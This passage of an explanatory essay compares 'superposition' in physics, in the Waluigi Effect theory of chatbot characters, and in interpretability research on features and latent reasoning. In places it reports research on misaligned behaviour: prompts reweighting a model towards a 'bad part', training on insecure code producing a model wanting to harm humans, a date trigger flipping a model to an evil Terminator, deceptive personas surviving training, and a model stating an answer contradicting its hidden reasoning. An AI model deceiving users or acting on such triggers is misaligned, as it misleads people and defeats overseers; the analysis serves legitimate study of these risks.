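| Average the probabilities | 25% |
| Average the logits | 3% |
| Add amplitudes, all positive | 16% |
| Add amplitudes, waluigi's sign reversed for praise only | 14% |
| Add amplitudes, waluigi's sign reversed for both outcomes | 84% |

The last figure is so high because reversing both signs cancels most of what the characters have in common, namely that neither is certain to mention croissants. A writer who claims that two characters are in quantum superposition therefore has to specify their phases before anyone can derive predictions from the claim, and *The Waluigi Effect* doesn't specify any.

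Of the three methods, only averaging the probabilities fits Nardo's argument that anything likely for the waluigi is somewhat likely for the chatbot. With averaged probabilities, a character with half the weight contributes half its probability, whatever the other character does. With averaged logits, the chatbot in the two-letter example could never say B or turn into a waluigi, because the luigi's logit for B is minus infinity and so the average is too.

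The mention of logits was probably a slip, since the formula in the same post multiplies and adds probabilities. The formula in the *Remarks* also averages distributions. Neither post includes measurements of how a network combines anything, so the choice between the methods is about the theory, and the network may work differently.

### Many ways to divide one chatbot

Even with the right kind of average, it isn't clear which characters to average over. Suppose a chatbot answers a question "yes" or "no" with equal probability. It could be an even mixture of a character who always says yes and one who always says no. It could just as well be an even mixture of one who says yes 90% of the time and one who says yes 10% of the time, or a single character who can't decide.

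More text narrows the choice of description but still leaves more than one. If the same speaker answers a second question of the same kind, the two answers always match in the always-yes and always-no mixture, match 82% of the time in the 90/10 mixture, and match half the time if an undecided character answers each question afresh. An observed match rate of 82% would rule out the first and third descriptions. But it would also fit a single character who repeats the first answer 82% of the time, or four characters who each have a fixed pair of answers.

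Nardo made this difficulty a central problem for the theory. The *Remarks* gives the example of a prompt saying that Alice tossed a coin 100 times, followed by the results. Suppose the model's output looks like a mixture of a fair coin with weight 0.9, a coin that always lands heads with weight 0.05 and one that always lands tails with weight 0.05. The model can always also be described as simulating one odd coin that behaves exactly as the output does, or as simulating 2¹⁰⁰ coins, each with a fixed sequence of results. Without a rule for choosing among these descriptions, Nardo writes, the theory is "either ill-defined, trivial, or arbitrary".

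The collapse story depends on how the chatbot is divided into characters. The two-letter chatbot can also be described as a single character who starts with a 1/4 chance of saying B and becomes less likely to say it after each A. Both descriptions give every text the same probability, but the single-character one has no separate luigi or waluigi to eliminate or reveal.

Nardo considers a practical answer, which is to prefer whichever division helps people predict the output. If a prompt contains a dialogue between Caesar and Cicero, a historian of the late Roman Republic is a good person to ask what comes next. On this view, saying that the model simulates the two men means only that such expertise helps predict the output. Nardo agrees about the historian but wants a more objective basis, a structure in the model itself that singles out one division. In the *Remarks*, Nardo looks to physics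 for a method and leaves the details to a later article.

The *Remarks* also correct the earlier terminology. The things being mixed should be whole scenarios, which Nardo calls premises and which can contain several characters. For example, the premise in which Bob secretly loves croissants also includes a breakfast tyranny and probably an uprising. Mixing premises is an improvement because a model predicts the whole text, not just one character's lines. It also means that a weight for "the waluigi" is a total over many stories, and someone has to decide which stories to include.

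### The problem of the same name in physics

Nardo calls this the preferred basis problem, after a problem in quantum mechanics. A basis is a set of states from which one can build all the others. Light that vibrates at 45 degrees is a superposition of horizontal and vertical, but in a basis made of the two diagonals, it is one of the basis states. Whether the light is "in superposition" depends on the basis one chooses. This is a problem for the many-worlds interpretation, which needs a reason to divide the state of the world into branches where a detector did or didn't click, when the mathematics allows many other divisions.

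A quantum system and a chatbot are alike in that each can be described in many ways, and only some of the descriptions contain familiar things. Physicists can partly explain why the familiar descriptions are favoured in the quantum case. Through decoherence, only certain states survive contact with their surroundings, so a detector quickly settles into "clicked" or "not clicked" rather than a sum or difference of the two. Researchers can measure this physical process, but it has no obvious counterpart in a chatbot's output. If something comparable favours one set of characters, the evidence would have to come from inside the network.

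Characters also differ from the states in a quantum basis. Those states are perfectly distinguishable, and their amplitudes change by a fixed rule when a physicist switches to another basis, whereas characters can overlap to any degree, as the 90/10 pair does.

A closer physical parallel is a mixture of polarized light. An even mixture of horizontally and vertically polarized light has the same density matrix as an even mixture of the two diagonal polarizations, so no measurement can distinguish them, even though they were prepared differently. Similarly, if a chatbot is equally likely to say yes or no and answers only one question, different mixtures of characters could produce the same answers. The problem also arises in statistics, where a mixture is called not identifiable when different components and weights produce the same data.

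### A well-behaved part and a badly behaved part

Some researchers use the idea of a mixture without most of the physics. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) has a section called "LLMs as a Superposition of Behaviors". The paper cites Nardo for the idea of a superposition of personas and explains it in brackets as a mixture of components that behave differently.

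Their construction starts from the sources of the training text. The model's distribution is a weighted sum of one distribution for each source, and some sources are more toxic than others. The researchers sort the components into two groups and add up each group, which gives

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

P₋ is the badly behaved part, P₊ is the well-behaved part, and α is the weight of the bad part before any prompt. Each sentence is also assumed to have a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The model's expected score is the weighted average of the two parts' expected scores.

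A small bad part may barely lower a model's expected score. If the bad part has weight α = 0.02 and scores −0.8, and the good part scores 0.9, the model's expected score is 0.866. A prompt then changes the weights by Bayes' rule. If the context contains a sentence that the bad part is nine times as likely as the good part to produce, the bad part's weight rises from 0.02 to 0.16. A second such sentence raises it to 0.62, and a third raises it to 0.94.

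Wolf and colleagues prove that prompts can reweight the parts in this way if the parts differ enough. Their result concerns text that someone supplies, so it doesn't show that a chatbot will drift towards the bad part without such prompts. It also doesn't require the bad part to be the natural opposite of the good one.

Any split into two parts satisfies the equation for the scores, so the researchers restrict their results to splits that suit their question, in which the parts are clearly distinct and the bad part has a negative score. They also found that good and bad inputs formed clusters in the internal numbers of Meta's LLaMA models, which they say approximately matches the mixture. The clusters show that a network distinguishes two kinds of text, but not that it contains two writers.

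### Training as evidence about a persona

Mixtures also give a clearer account of what training could do to a waluigi. Nardo argues that developers cannot remove deceptive waluigis with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model towards answers that people rate highly, because the waluigis give those answers too. A commenter illustrated this with a mixture that starts with equal weights for a luigi, a waluigi and Bowser, an open villain from the same games. Training eliminates Bowser and leaves the other two at 1/2 each. The waluigi does not gain on the luigi, because both give the approved answers.

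Nardo went further and imagined a population of 1,000 simulacra in which the survivors see others killed off for bad behaviour and become deceptive to save themselves. A commenter objected that training adjusts a single model rather than selecting from a set of separate beings. The components of a mixture are probability distributions, and one distribution cannot notice that another's weight has fallen.

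Anthropic's *The persona selection model* also treats training examples as evidence. It credits the idea to Janus, Shanahan and others, and says the Assistant need not be a single coherent persona in all contexts.

Evidence of this kind can produce something much like a waluigi. A model trained to write insecure computer code for people who asked for ordinary code later expressed a wish to harm humans, although the training examples didn't mention harm. *The persona selection model* explains that secretly inserting a security flaw is evidence of malice. When researchers changed the prompts so that users asked for insecure code, training on the same code no longer had this effect, because writing it was now a sign of following instructions.

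Another case comes even closer to Nardo's idea. Researchers trained a model to answer like the good Terminator of *Terminator 2*. When told that the year was 1984, when the original film is set, the model behaved like the evil one. Training on the hero had made his villainous version available, but the switch relied on a date in the prompt and the fact that the Terminator is evil in the first film and good in the second. The result does not support the idea that the model would have turned evil by itself.

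The same reasoning makes Anthropic's researchers wary of training a chatbot to deny that it has moral status. The training might instead teach the model to portray an Assistant that believes it has moral status and is lying. Such a character would be a waluigi, though the researchers don't use that term. They present this outcome as a possible side effect, not one they have observed.

Other evidence counts against a general tendency for characters to turn into their opposites. According to *the persona selection model*, Tice and colleagues (2026) found that adding descriptions of AI systems behaving well to a model's pre-training text made the resulting assistant behave better, while adding descriptions of bad behaviour made it behave worse. If describing a luigi mainly produced a waluigi, the extra good examples should have made the assistant behave worse.

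Like Nardo's theory, persona selection has the weakness that it can explain a great deal after the fact. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its hidden reasoning that it does, told the user that it doesn't, and then corrected itself. Few people would behave like this. The researchers' best guess is that the model was trying to portray an Assistant with contradictory traits and did it badly. That may be right, but if we can choose the persona freely and also blame poor acting, we can explain almost any reply. The insecure-code experiment is a better test, because the code stayed the same and only its implications about the writer changed.

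The researchers say they are unsure how completely personas explain a chatbot's behaviour. They are also unsure whether *the persona selection model* will describe future chatbots, because developers are using more and more reinforcement learning after pre-training.

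## Superposition of features, a different thing with the same name

Nardo's difficulty about how to divide a chatbot into characters would be smaller if something inside the network gave a reason to prefer one division. Interpretability researchers study the inside of networks, but they use "superposition" to mean a way of storing features, which can occur just as well in a network that only classifies photographs of dogs.

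### Features as directions

A language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers for every token it processes. In a large model, each list has thousands of entries. One can picture the list as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions, just as two numbers give an arrow on a sheet of paper.

A feature is a property of the input that the activations record, such as whether a clause describes music or whether a token refers to Martin Luther King. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat each feature as a direction in this space. The activations are then a sum:

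h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

Here h is the arrow for the activations, W₁ is the direction of the first feature, and x₁ is that feature's strength. Taking the dot product of h with a feature's direction, by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results, gives a reading of the feature's strength. If all the directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, every reading is exact.

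The best-known evidence for this picture comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. Subtracting the embedding for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to the embedding for "queen", as we would expect if royalty and gender each had its own direction.

Some features have their own neuron, meaning one entry in the list, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. One explanation is that the network records more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons.

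A space with n dimensions can have at most n directions that are all at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network that can tolerate slight overlaps could therefore store far more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition and define it only as "more features than dimensions."

A feature is harder to define. Elhage and colleagues favour defining it as whatever a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with its own neuron, and they admit that this definition is slightly circular.

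### Five features in two dimensions

To show that superposition can happen, the researchers trained networks small enough to draw. The input is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then recover the original:

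h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions. Multiplying h by Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, takes the dot product of h with each direction. Adding b shifts these products up or down, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance.

A network with two dimensions for five features stores more of them when they are sparser, meaning more often absent. If the features are present nearly all the time, the network stores the two most important at right angles and drops the other three. If each feature is absent 80% of the time, it stores four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

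Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the others are 144 degrees apart. The dot product of two arrows of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. When only feature 1 is on, at full strength, the readings are 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two, although those four features are absent. Interpretability researchers use the word "interference" for this overlap.

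ReLU removes the two negative readings without changing the positive ones. Removing the 0.31s takes a threshold, which a negative b provides. With b at −0.31, the neighbours' readings drop to zero, but the reading for feature 1 drops to 0.69. Making all the arrows about 20% longer and setting b to −0.45 brings it back to 1 and keeps the neighbours at zero. But a feature present at half strength would then read 0.28 instead of 0.5. Removing all the overlap therefore distorts weak features, and the trained networks ended up with a slightly negative b and somewhat longer arrows.

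More serious errors occur when several features are present together. The table gives the readings before any threshold is applied, with the features numbered around the pentagon.

| Switched on | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
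| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When features 1 and 2 are on together, both readings are too strong, but after ReLU the output still shows the right pair. When features 1 and 3 are on, their arrows add up to one pointing exactly along feature 2, so feature 2 gets the strongest reading even though it is off. If all five are on, the arrows cancel completely and the activations are the same as if none were.

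Sparsity makes such errors rare enough that the gain outweighs them. If each of the five features is present 10% of the time, then when one is on, the other four are all off with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If each is present only 1% of the time, that probability rises to about 96%. The features of real text are probably sparse too. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about several of the paper's authors, whose names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens.

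The threshold matters as much as the sparsity. Without ReLU, the network cannot remove the overlap between features, so storing more features than it has dimensions never helps.

Networks can also calculate with features stored in this way, without separating them first. In another experiment, a network with 40 neurons computed the absolute values of 100 features. Doing this exactly takes two neurons per feature, so without sharing neurons between features, the network could have handled only 20. When the features were sparse enough, every neuron took part in several calculations, and the results were still useful approximations.

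### Three meanings side by side

The word "superposition" now has three meanings, which differ on almost every point.

| | Physics | Chatbot characters | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is combined | States of a physical system, such as a photon's two paths | Probability distributions over text, one for each character | Directions in activation space, one for each feature |
| Coefficients | Amplitudes, which can be negative or complex and whose squared sizes sum to 1 | Weights, which are never negative and sum to 1 | Strengths, which don't have to sum to anything |
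| Alternatives, or all present? | Alternative results of a measurement | Alternative accounts of who is speaking | Any number can be present at once |
| Where the combination exists | In the state of the system | In a description of the model's output | In the network's activations |
| What ends it | Measurement | Further text, if it clearly favours one character | A change to the network, such as retraining |

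Features stored together can all be correct at once, unlike rival outcomes. After a model reads "The ship's doctor wrote to his sister in French," its activations may record a doctor, a ship, a letter, a family relationship and the past tense, and all of these are correct. The doctor and the pirate in the cabin doorway, by contrast, competed for a single line of dialogue, so any evidence for one counted against the other.

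Sampling a token adds it to the context but leaves the features in superposition. The next pass through the network uses the same feature directions, because training fixed them in the parameters. Elhage and colleagues removed superposition from their toy networks by penalizing activations during training, but the networks then made larger errors.

To separate the features, researchers use a second network called a sparse autoencoder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. The autoencoder learns a list of directions, often many times as many as the model has dimensions, and has to rebuild each set of activations from just a few of them. This produces a list of the features present and their strengths, and the presence of one feature doesn't rule out the others. The researchers work on copies of the activations, so the analysis doesn't disturb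 the model.

Similar arrangements can count as superposition in physics but not in interpretability. The photon's two paths correspond to two directions at right angles in a two-dimensional space, and a photon with amplitude on both is in superposition. Two features at right angles in two dimensions are not in superposition, even if both are fully present, because the space has enough dimensions for both. The pentagon's five features are in superposition even when only one of them, or none, is present, because the term describes how the network stores features, not which ones it is storing at the time.

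"Interference" also means different things in the two fields, though both kinds involve adding positive and negative numbers. In physics, interference is the evidence for a superposition, because it explains why no photons reach D1. Between features, interference is a drawback of storing them in overlapping directions, and the −0.81 in the pentagon is an error that ReLU removes.

### How the meanings get mixed up

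Some of the confusion comes from shared vocabulary. Both fields use the words "superposition" and "interference", and both have a term for a special basis. Nardo borrowed the "preferred basis" problem from physics to ask which characters a chatbot consists of. Elhage and colleagues say a layer has a "privileged basis" when the network's design singles out the individual neurons, for instance by applying ReLU to each one separately.

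"Simulate" is another shared word. According to *Toy Models of Superposition*, a network with features in superposition noisily simulates a larger network in which every feature has its own neuron. In *Simulators*, Janus meant that GPT simulates characters and scenes. The review by Bereska and Gavves lists the superposition hypothesis in the same chart of core concepts as a simulation hypothesis credited to Janus and to Shanahan and colleagues. The first is about how networks store features and the second is about what they learn to imitate, but a newcomer who reads both could easily conclude that the things in superposition are the simulated characters.

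Elhage and colleagues also compare their results with physics, including quantum physics. In one experiment, they trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity, and calculated the average number of dimensions each stored feature used. As the features became sparser, this average stayed at 1, and later at 1/2, over wide ranges instead of falling smoothly. At 1/2, two features share each dimension by pointing in opposite directions. The researchers write that their graph of this average "very vaguely resembles the fractional quantum Hall effect", in which the electrical conductance of a thin layer stays at simple fractions of a basic unit while the magnetic field changes.

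They describe training in similar terms. A feature's share of a dimension can stay constant for a long time and then change abruptly, and they call these changes "energy level" jumps. Both comparisons concern the shapes of graphs. The networks involve no amplitudes, and all their arithmetic is like that in the pentagon table. The researchers also compare their results with the phases of ice and with the problem of arranging electrons on a sphere as far apart as possible, neither of which depends on superposition in the physicist's sense.

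Writers also move from claims about word probabilities to claims about neurons. In the comments on the Waluigi post, one commenter doubted that "superposition" could help anyone who could not inspect the neurons, since outsiders see only words. Another replied that each new word sharply narrows the possible continuations, and that the structure of the activations should roughly match the remaining uncertainty.

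The first half of that reply is about output, which the mixture formula describes without reference to neurons. The second half is a prediction about the inside of the network. It may well be right, but it needs separate evidence because the narrowing of the output doesn't prove it. Neither half has anything to do with storing more features than there are dimensions. The same commenter argued, more fairly, that much of what people find quantum-sounding about chatbots is the ordinary strangeness of probability.

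Superposition has a second technical sense within machine learning. Elhage and colleagues mention that Cheung and colleagues had earlier asked whether one set of parameters could hold several completely independent models. The aim was to stop networks from forgetting old tasks when they learn new ones. These models were not characters in a conversation, though the idea sounds more like a chatbot with many characters than feature superposition does.

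### Directions for characters

The two subjects overlap because researchers have looked for directions in a model's activations that correspond to characters. If activations record properties of a text, one of those properties could be which character is speaking.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to study why training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, as in the insecure-code experiment. Of the directions the autoencoder found, number 10 was the most effective at pushing the original model towards such behaviour. Quotations from morally questionable characters in the training text activated it most strongly. It also responded to prompts that tried to change the model's idea of who the Assistant was. The paper calls it the "toxic persona" and argues that it represents a simulated character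 with consistent traits rather than a single trait such as rudeness.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped a much larger set of characters. (The first author, Christina Lu, is not the Lu who worked on *Large Language Models are Superpositions of All Characters*.) They studied three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and used a chatbot to help draw up a list of 275 roles, ranging from reviewer and consultant to ghost, pirate and hive.

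For each role, the researchers wrote five instructions to play it and combined each with 240 questions, such as how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 replies per role. Another model judged whether each reply played the role fully, partly or not at all, and they discarded the replies that didn't play it at all. They then averaged the activations from a middle layer of the network over all the tokens of the remaining replies. Each average is an arrow that represents the role. Roles with enough full and partial performances got a separate arrow for each kind. This produced between 377 and 463 arrows for each model.

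Principal component analysis, a standard method, then identified the directions along which the roles' arrows varied most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation. The direction with the most variation was nearly the same in all three models, with roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant at one end and bards, ghosts and other fantastical figures at the other. On a scale where the most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the models' ordinary Assistant was 0.03 from the consultant end, whereas on the other main directions it was somewhere in the middle.

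The researchers subtracted the average for the fully played roles from the average for the ordinary Assistant to get a direction that others could compute for any model. They named this direction the Assistant Axis, and it was much the same as that of the first component.

This correlation could be a by-product of something else, such as a difference in vocabulary, so the researchers changed the activations directly, a method called steering. As the model wrote each token, they added an arrow that pointed away from the Assistant. They tested this on 50 roles that the models normally play while still identifying as AI systems. When the researchers told Qwen to be a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen, a large language model. With steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. Stronger steering often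 produced mystical or theatrical prose. These results show that the direction causally affects which character the text portrays.

The researchers also used the axis to follow a character through a conversation. They had other chatbots play the users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models stayed close to the Assistant end of the axis during coding and writing tasks but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

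The position of a reply depended mainly on the user's latest message. A statistical model using only the meaning of that message could account for 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. This dependence on the latest message is some evidence against a collapse that settles the character for good, because the position would then be expected to stay the same whatever the user wrote next. The evidence isn't conclusive, because each message was a response to the conversation so far, so earlier turns could have influenced the position through it.

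### Why a strength is not a probability

Even if a chatbot's network stored a direction for pirates in superposition with many other features, the pirate character would not be in superposition in the sense that Shanahan and colleagues or Nardo meant.

The pirate direction would overlap slightly with the directions of other features, perhaps including one for tax law. Whenever the pirate feature was on, the tax-law feature would read slightly above or below zero. This overlap would be the same even if the first line of the text had clearly identified the speaker as a pirate, so it wouldn't mean that the chatbot was undecided between being a pirate and discussing tax law.

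Feature strengths also don't have to sum to 1, as the weights of characters in the mixture do. The doctor and the pirate can't both have a weight of 0.9, but a doctor feature and a pirate feature can both be strong in the same activations. The obvious reading is then a ship's surgeon who talks like a pirate, which is a third character and not an uncertain choice between the first two.

An average reading near the middle of the Assistant Axis is therefore ambiguous. If the Assistant end is 1 and the opposite end is 0, ten replies could average 0.5 because all ten were at 0.5, in the voice of a slightly theatrical consultant, or because five came from a plain consultant at 1 and five from a bard at 0. Only the second case resembles a mixture of two characters, and telling the two cases apart requires looking at the individual replies.

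Lu and colleagues told the model which role to play, kept only the replies in which it played that role, and measured its activations on that finished text. Their arrows therefore describe characters that the context had already largely settled. A study of undecided characters would have to measure the activations before the first word that reveals the character, and compare them with the probabilities of the possible continuations. A network may store those probabilities too, but that would be a separate discovery.

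The map of roles also doesn't show that the network uses feature superposition. Superposition requires more features than dimensions, and the researchers had at most 463 arrows in spaces with thousands of dimensions. The arrows for an evaluator and a reviewer probably lie close together because evaluators and reviewers talk alike, rather than because the network ran out of room. The small number of main directions supports this, since roles that overlapped for lack of room would probably spread out as the pentagon's corners do.

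The map is still relevant to the problem of dividing a chatbot into characters, because it offers a division based on the network's internals. It places characters anywhere along a few scales, whereas Nardo lists separate luigis and waluigis with a weight for each. These scales accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations across ordinary chatbot replies, and the rest presumably reflects the content and wording of the replies. The scales also depend in part on the 275 roles that the researchers chose.

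### The feature hypothesis in 2026

The toy networks show that superposition is possible. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI replicated the main results before publication, and Elhage and colleagues printed their comments with the paper. It is less certain that large language models work in the same way. Barez and colleagues write that for these models superposition "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact".

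Two kinds of evidence support feature superposition. First, neurons that respond to several unrelated things are very common. Second, sparse autoencoders have extracted millions of features from large models, many of them easier to interpret than single neurons, and some of these features change the model's behaviour when researchers steer with them.

But both findings have other possible explanations. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, and the features' directions are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons. Each neuron then responds to both features, with a reading of 0.71 or −0.71, even though the layer has room for both and a reading along each feature's own direction is exact. Bereska and Gavves mention random noise during training as another possible cause, because it encourages a network to spread a feature over several neurons. Barez and colleagues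 cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons responded to several features even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Barez and colleagues add that autoencoders can find interpretable features in networks without superposition.

The idea that features are directions is also less general than it was, because some concepts do not fit on a single line. Bereska and Gavves report that Engels and colleagues found language models arranging the days of the week in a circle and using it to do calculations with days. The circle looks rather like the pentagon, but the overlap between neighbours, which is noise in the pentagon, is useful here because Tuesday is next to Wednesday. One could count the days as seven features in two dimensions, which would be superposition, or as one circular feature that needs two dimensions, which would not.

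The choice of description can also make a feature look more complicated than it is. Researchers studying a network trained on the board game Othello found no simple directions for black and white pieces. Others then looked for "my pieces" and "the opponent's pieces" and found directions for those.

Barez and colleagues conclude that directions are a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law. Lu and colleagues call the assumption behind their own axis, that the Assistant corresponds to one direction, "likely flawed". They suspect that part of the Assistant is in the parameters and doesn't show up in the activations. They also note that their three models were not among the most capable available and that they did not test models with hidden reasoning.

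Even if the hypothesis were false for large models, the arithmetic of the doctor and the pirate would stay the same, because it uses only word probabilities.

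## Whether a network holds several possibilities at once

Word probabilities show that a chatbot could say several different things, but not that the network represents each one separately. The 0.206 probability of "Arr", for instance, doesn't show whether the network represents the pirate separately. Researchers would have to examine the network's activations to find out.

Researchers have tested this in two main ways. Some feed a network inputs meant to contain several candidates and check what happens to them. Others train networks on artificial sequences from a source with a hidden state, then check whether the activations record how probable each state is. Researchers using the first method have mostly found that the candidates disappear, while those using the second have repeatedly found the probabilities in the activations.

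### Reasoning without words

Language models often solve hard problems better if they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Those steps consist of ordinary tokens, so the software has to pick one token before the network can compute the next. In latent reasoning, the software instead feeds the network lists of numbers that need not correspond to any single token. Some researchers hoped that such a list could hold several candidate steps at once, so the model could explore them all before committing to an answer.

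Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) tested this idea in *The Illusion of Superposition?*. They define a model as reasoning in superposition if its hidden state "encodes in token space a distribution over multiple candidate continuations". This is another meaning of the word, with no amplitudes and no requirement that features outnumber dimensions. Any model that is unsure of the next word would qualify, as in the ship example, where the last hidden state gave "harbour" a probability of 0.4 and "storm" 0.2. The experiments applied a stricter test by checking whether several candidates remain inside the network and help it reach the answer.

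### Blended words

Soft Thinking, which needs no extra training, feeds the network a probability-weighted blend of tokens, like the method that *Stream of Belief* describes. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues blended the 15 most probable tokens, so after "The ship sailed into the", the next input would be a blend of "harbour", "storm", "night" and a dozen others.

The researchers gave 500 mathematics problems to QwQ-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering. At every 50th step, they ran the network once with the blend and once with only the most probable token. The two sets of activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction.

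They also used the logit lens, which applies the network's final multiplication and softmax to an earlier layer to show which tokens that layer already favours. In the middle layers, the blend and the single token gave almost identical distributions.

However, most of the blends consisted almost entirely of one token, so there was little else to lose. Entropy, −Σ p ln p, is a standard measure of spread. It is 0 when one token has all the weight and 1.10 when three tokens share it equally. The blends in QwQ-32B had an average entropy of 0.18, about the same as two tokens with weights of 96% and 4%. A network would probably process such a blend much like the main token alone. Many of the blends also combined tokens such as an opening parenthesis and an opening brace, which hardly represent different lines of thought.

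To deal with the first problem, the researchers gave the top 3, 10 or 15 tokens equal weights. The activations in the middle layers were still close to those for the top token alone. This is better evidence that the alternatives disappear, though the earlier text may explain part of the result. The network had just used that text to compute which token was most probable, and it could do so again whatever the blend contained.

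In a further test, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fed Pythia-1B, a smaller model, equal blends of randomly chosen tokens. The entropy fell sharply in the last layers, but stayed near its maximum in a copy with random parameters. Versions of Pythia saved during training show that this fall developed gradually. The researchers conclude that training on next-token prediction biases a model towards committing to one token. Low entropy in the last layer shows that the prediction is confident, but not which of the blended tokens, if any, the network settled on.

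The blends didn't help QwQ-32B solve the problems either. It got 97.1% right with ordinary tokens and between 96.5% and 96.8% with blends weighted by probability. Equal blends of three tokens lowered the score to 94.0% and made the answers about a quarter longer.

### Puzzles with branching paths

Another method, Coconut, feeds the network's last hidden state back in as the next input. Developers usually further train a model that can write out its reasoning, replacing the written steps with these latent steps one at a time.

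The Coconut paper tested its model on puzzles about made-up categories. In one example, every dax is both a wug and a zug, and every wug is a blicket. Given that Rex is a dax, the solver must decide whether he is a blicket or a gorple. A solver that follows only "zug" reaches a dead end and has to go back, while one that carries both "wug" and "zug" forward reaches "blicket" at the next step. The researchers designed the task to reward this kind of parallel search and reported signs of it in their model.

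Rizvi-Martel and colleagues checked by removing the latent steps. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | With latent steps | Without latent steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| SmolLM2-135M, fine-tuned | 93.3 | 92.3 |
| SmolLM2-360M, fine-tuned | 98.7 | 98.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, fine-tuned | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 layers, trained from scratch, one run | 94.5 | 13.8 |
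| 2 layers, trained from scratch, average of three runs | 96.0 | 30.9 |
| 8 layers, trained from scratch, average of three runs | 83.4 | 67.9 |
| 12 layers, trained from scratch, average of three runs | 71.7 | 54.4 |

The fine-tuned models lost at most one percentage point, so they hardly needed the latent steps. The logit lens suggests why. In GPT-2 with Coconut, the final answer was already the leading prediction at the first latent step and remained so. A version that wrote out its reasoning favoured the correct next category at each step and the answer only at the end. GPT-2 with Coconut had apparently learned to get the answer from the question in a single pass and then copy it through the remaining steps.

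The small models trained from scratch on a simplified version of the puzzles behaved differently. At the intermediate steps, the correct next category had the highest probability, but the other categories the solver could have moved to kept a substantial share. This is the only case where the researchers found signs of several candidates.

Those signs are weaker than the drop from 94.5% to 13.8% suggests. If the simplified puzzles also offered two possible answers, guessing would score 50%, so a lower score would mean that removing the latent steps disrupted the model as well as depriving it of useful work. The probability left on the other categories could also just reflect uncertainty about the next step. To show that the model was using the alternatives, an experimenter would have to erase them one at a time and see how the later steps changed.

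Accuracy depended heavily on width, the number of entries in the hidden state. With two layers, models scored 64.9% at a width of 64 and 91.6% at a width of 384. Adding layers to the narrow models barely helped, and the best reached 68.3%. The puzzles involved about 28 categories, so a narrow hidden state may not have enough room to keep the candidates apart.

The researchers did not test models that learn latent reasoning by reinforcement learning, or models that run the same layers repeatedly. They also cite Deng and colleagues, who claim to have found a training method that produces superposition in language models. The negative result applies to two well-known methods and may not hold for latent reasoning in general.

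### Belief states

The second approach starts with a source whose hidden state affects the tokens but never appears among them, much as an unnamed speaker affects the dialogue. Riechers and colleagues used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three letters, a, b and c. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then produces the letter that matches its state with probability 0.85 or each of the other two letters with probability 0.075.

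Someone who sees only the letters can't be sure of the state but can work out how probable each state is. These probabilities form a belief state, which contains everything the letters so far reveal about the letters to come.

| Letters so far | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| a | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| a, a | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| a, b | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

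To get the last row from the second, we first allow for a possible move, which changes the probabilities to 0.773, 0.114 and 0.114. We then multiply each one by the chance of a "b" in that state (0.075, 0.85 and 0.075) and rescale the results to sum to 1. The method is the same as for the doctor and the pirate, except that here the hidden state can change.

We can draw each belief state as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. The points that the letters can lead to make up a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

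Riechers and colleagues trained small networks to predict the next letter in sequences of eight. One was a four-layer transformer, the type of network that chatbots use, and the others were older designs. The researchers did not give the networks the hidden states. After training, they found a single linear map for each design, a fixed set of multiplications and additions, that turned the activations for any sequence into its belief state. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal in detail. Networks with random parameters gave a much poorer fit.

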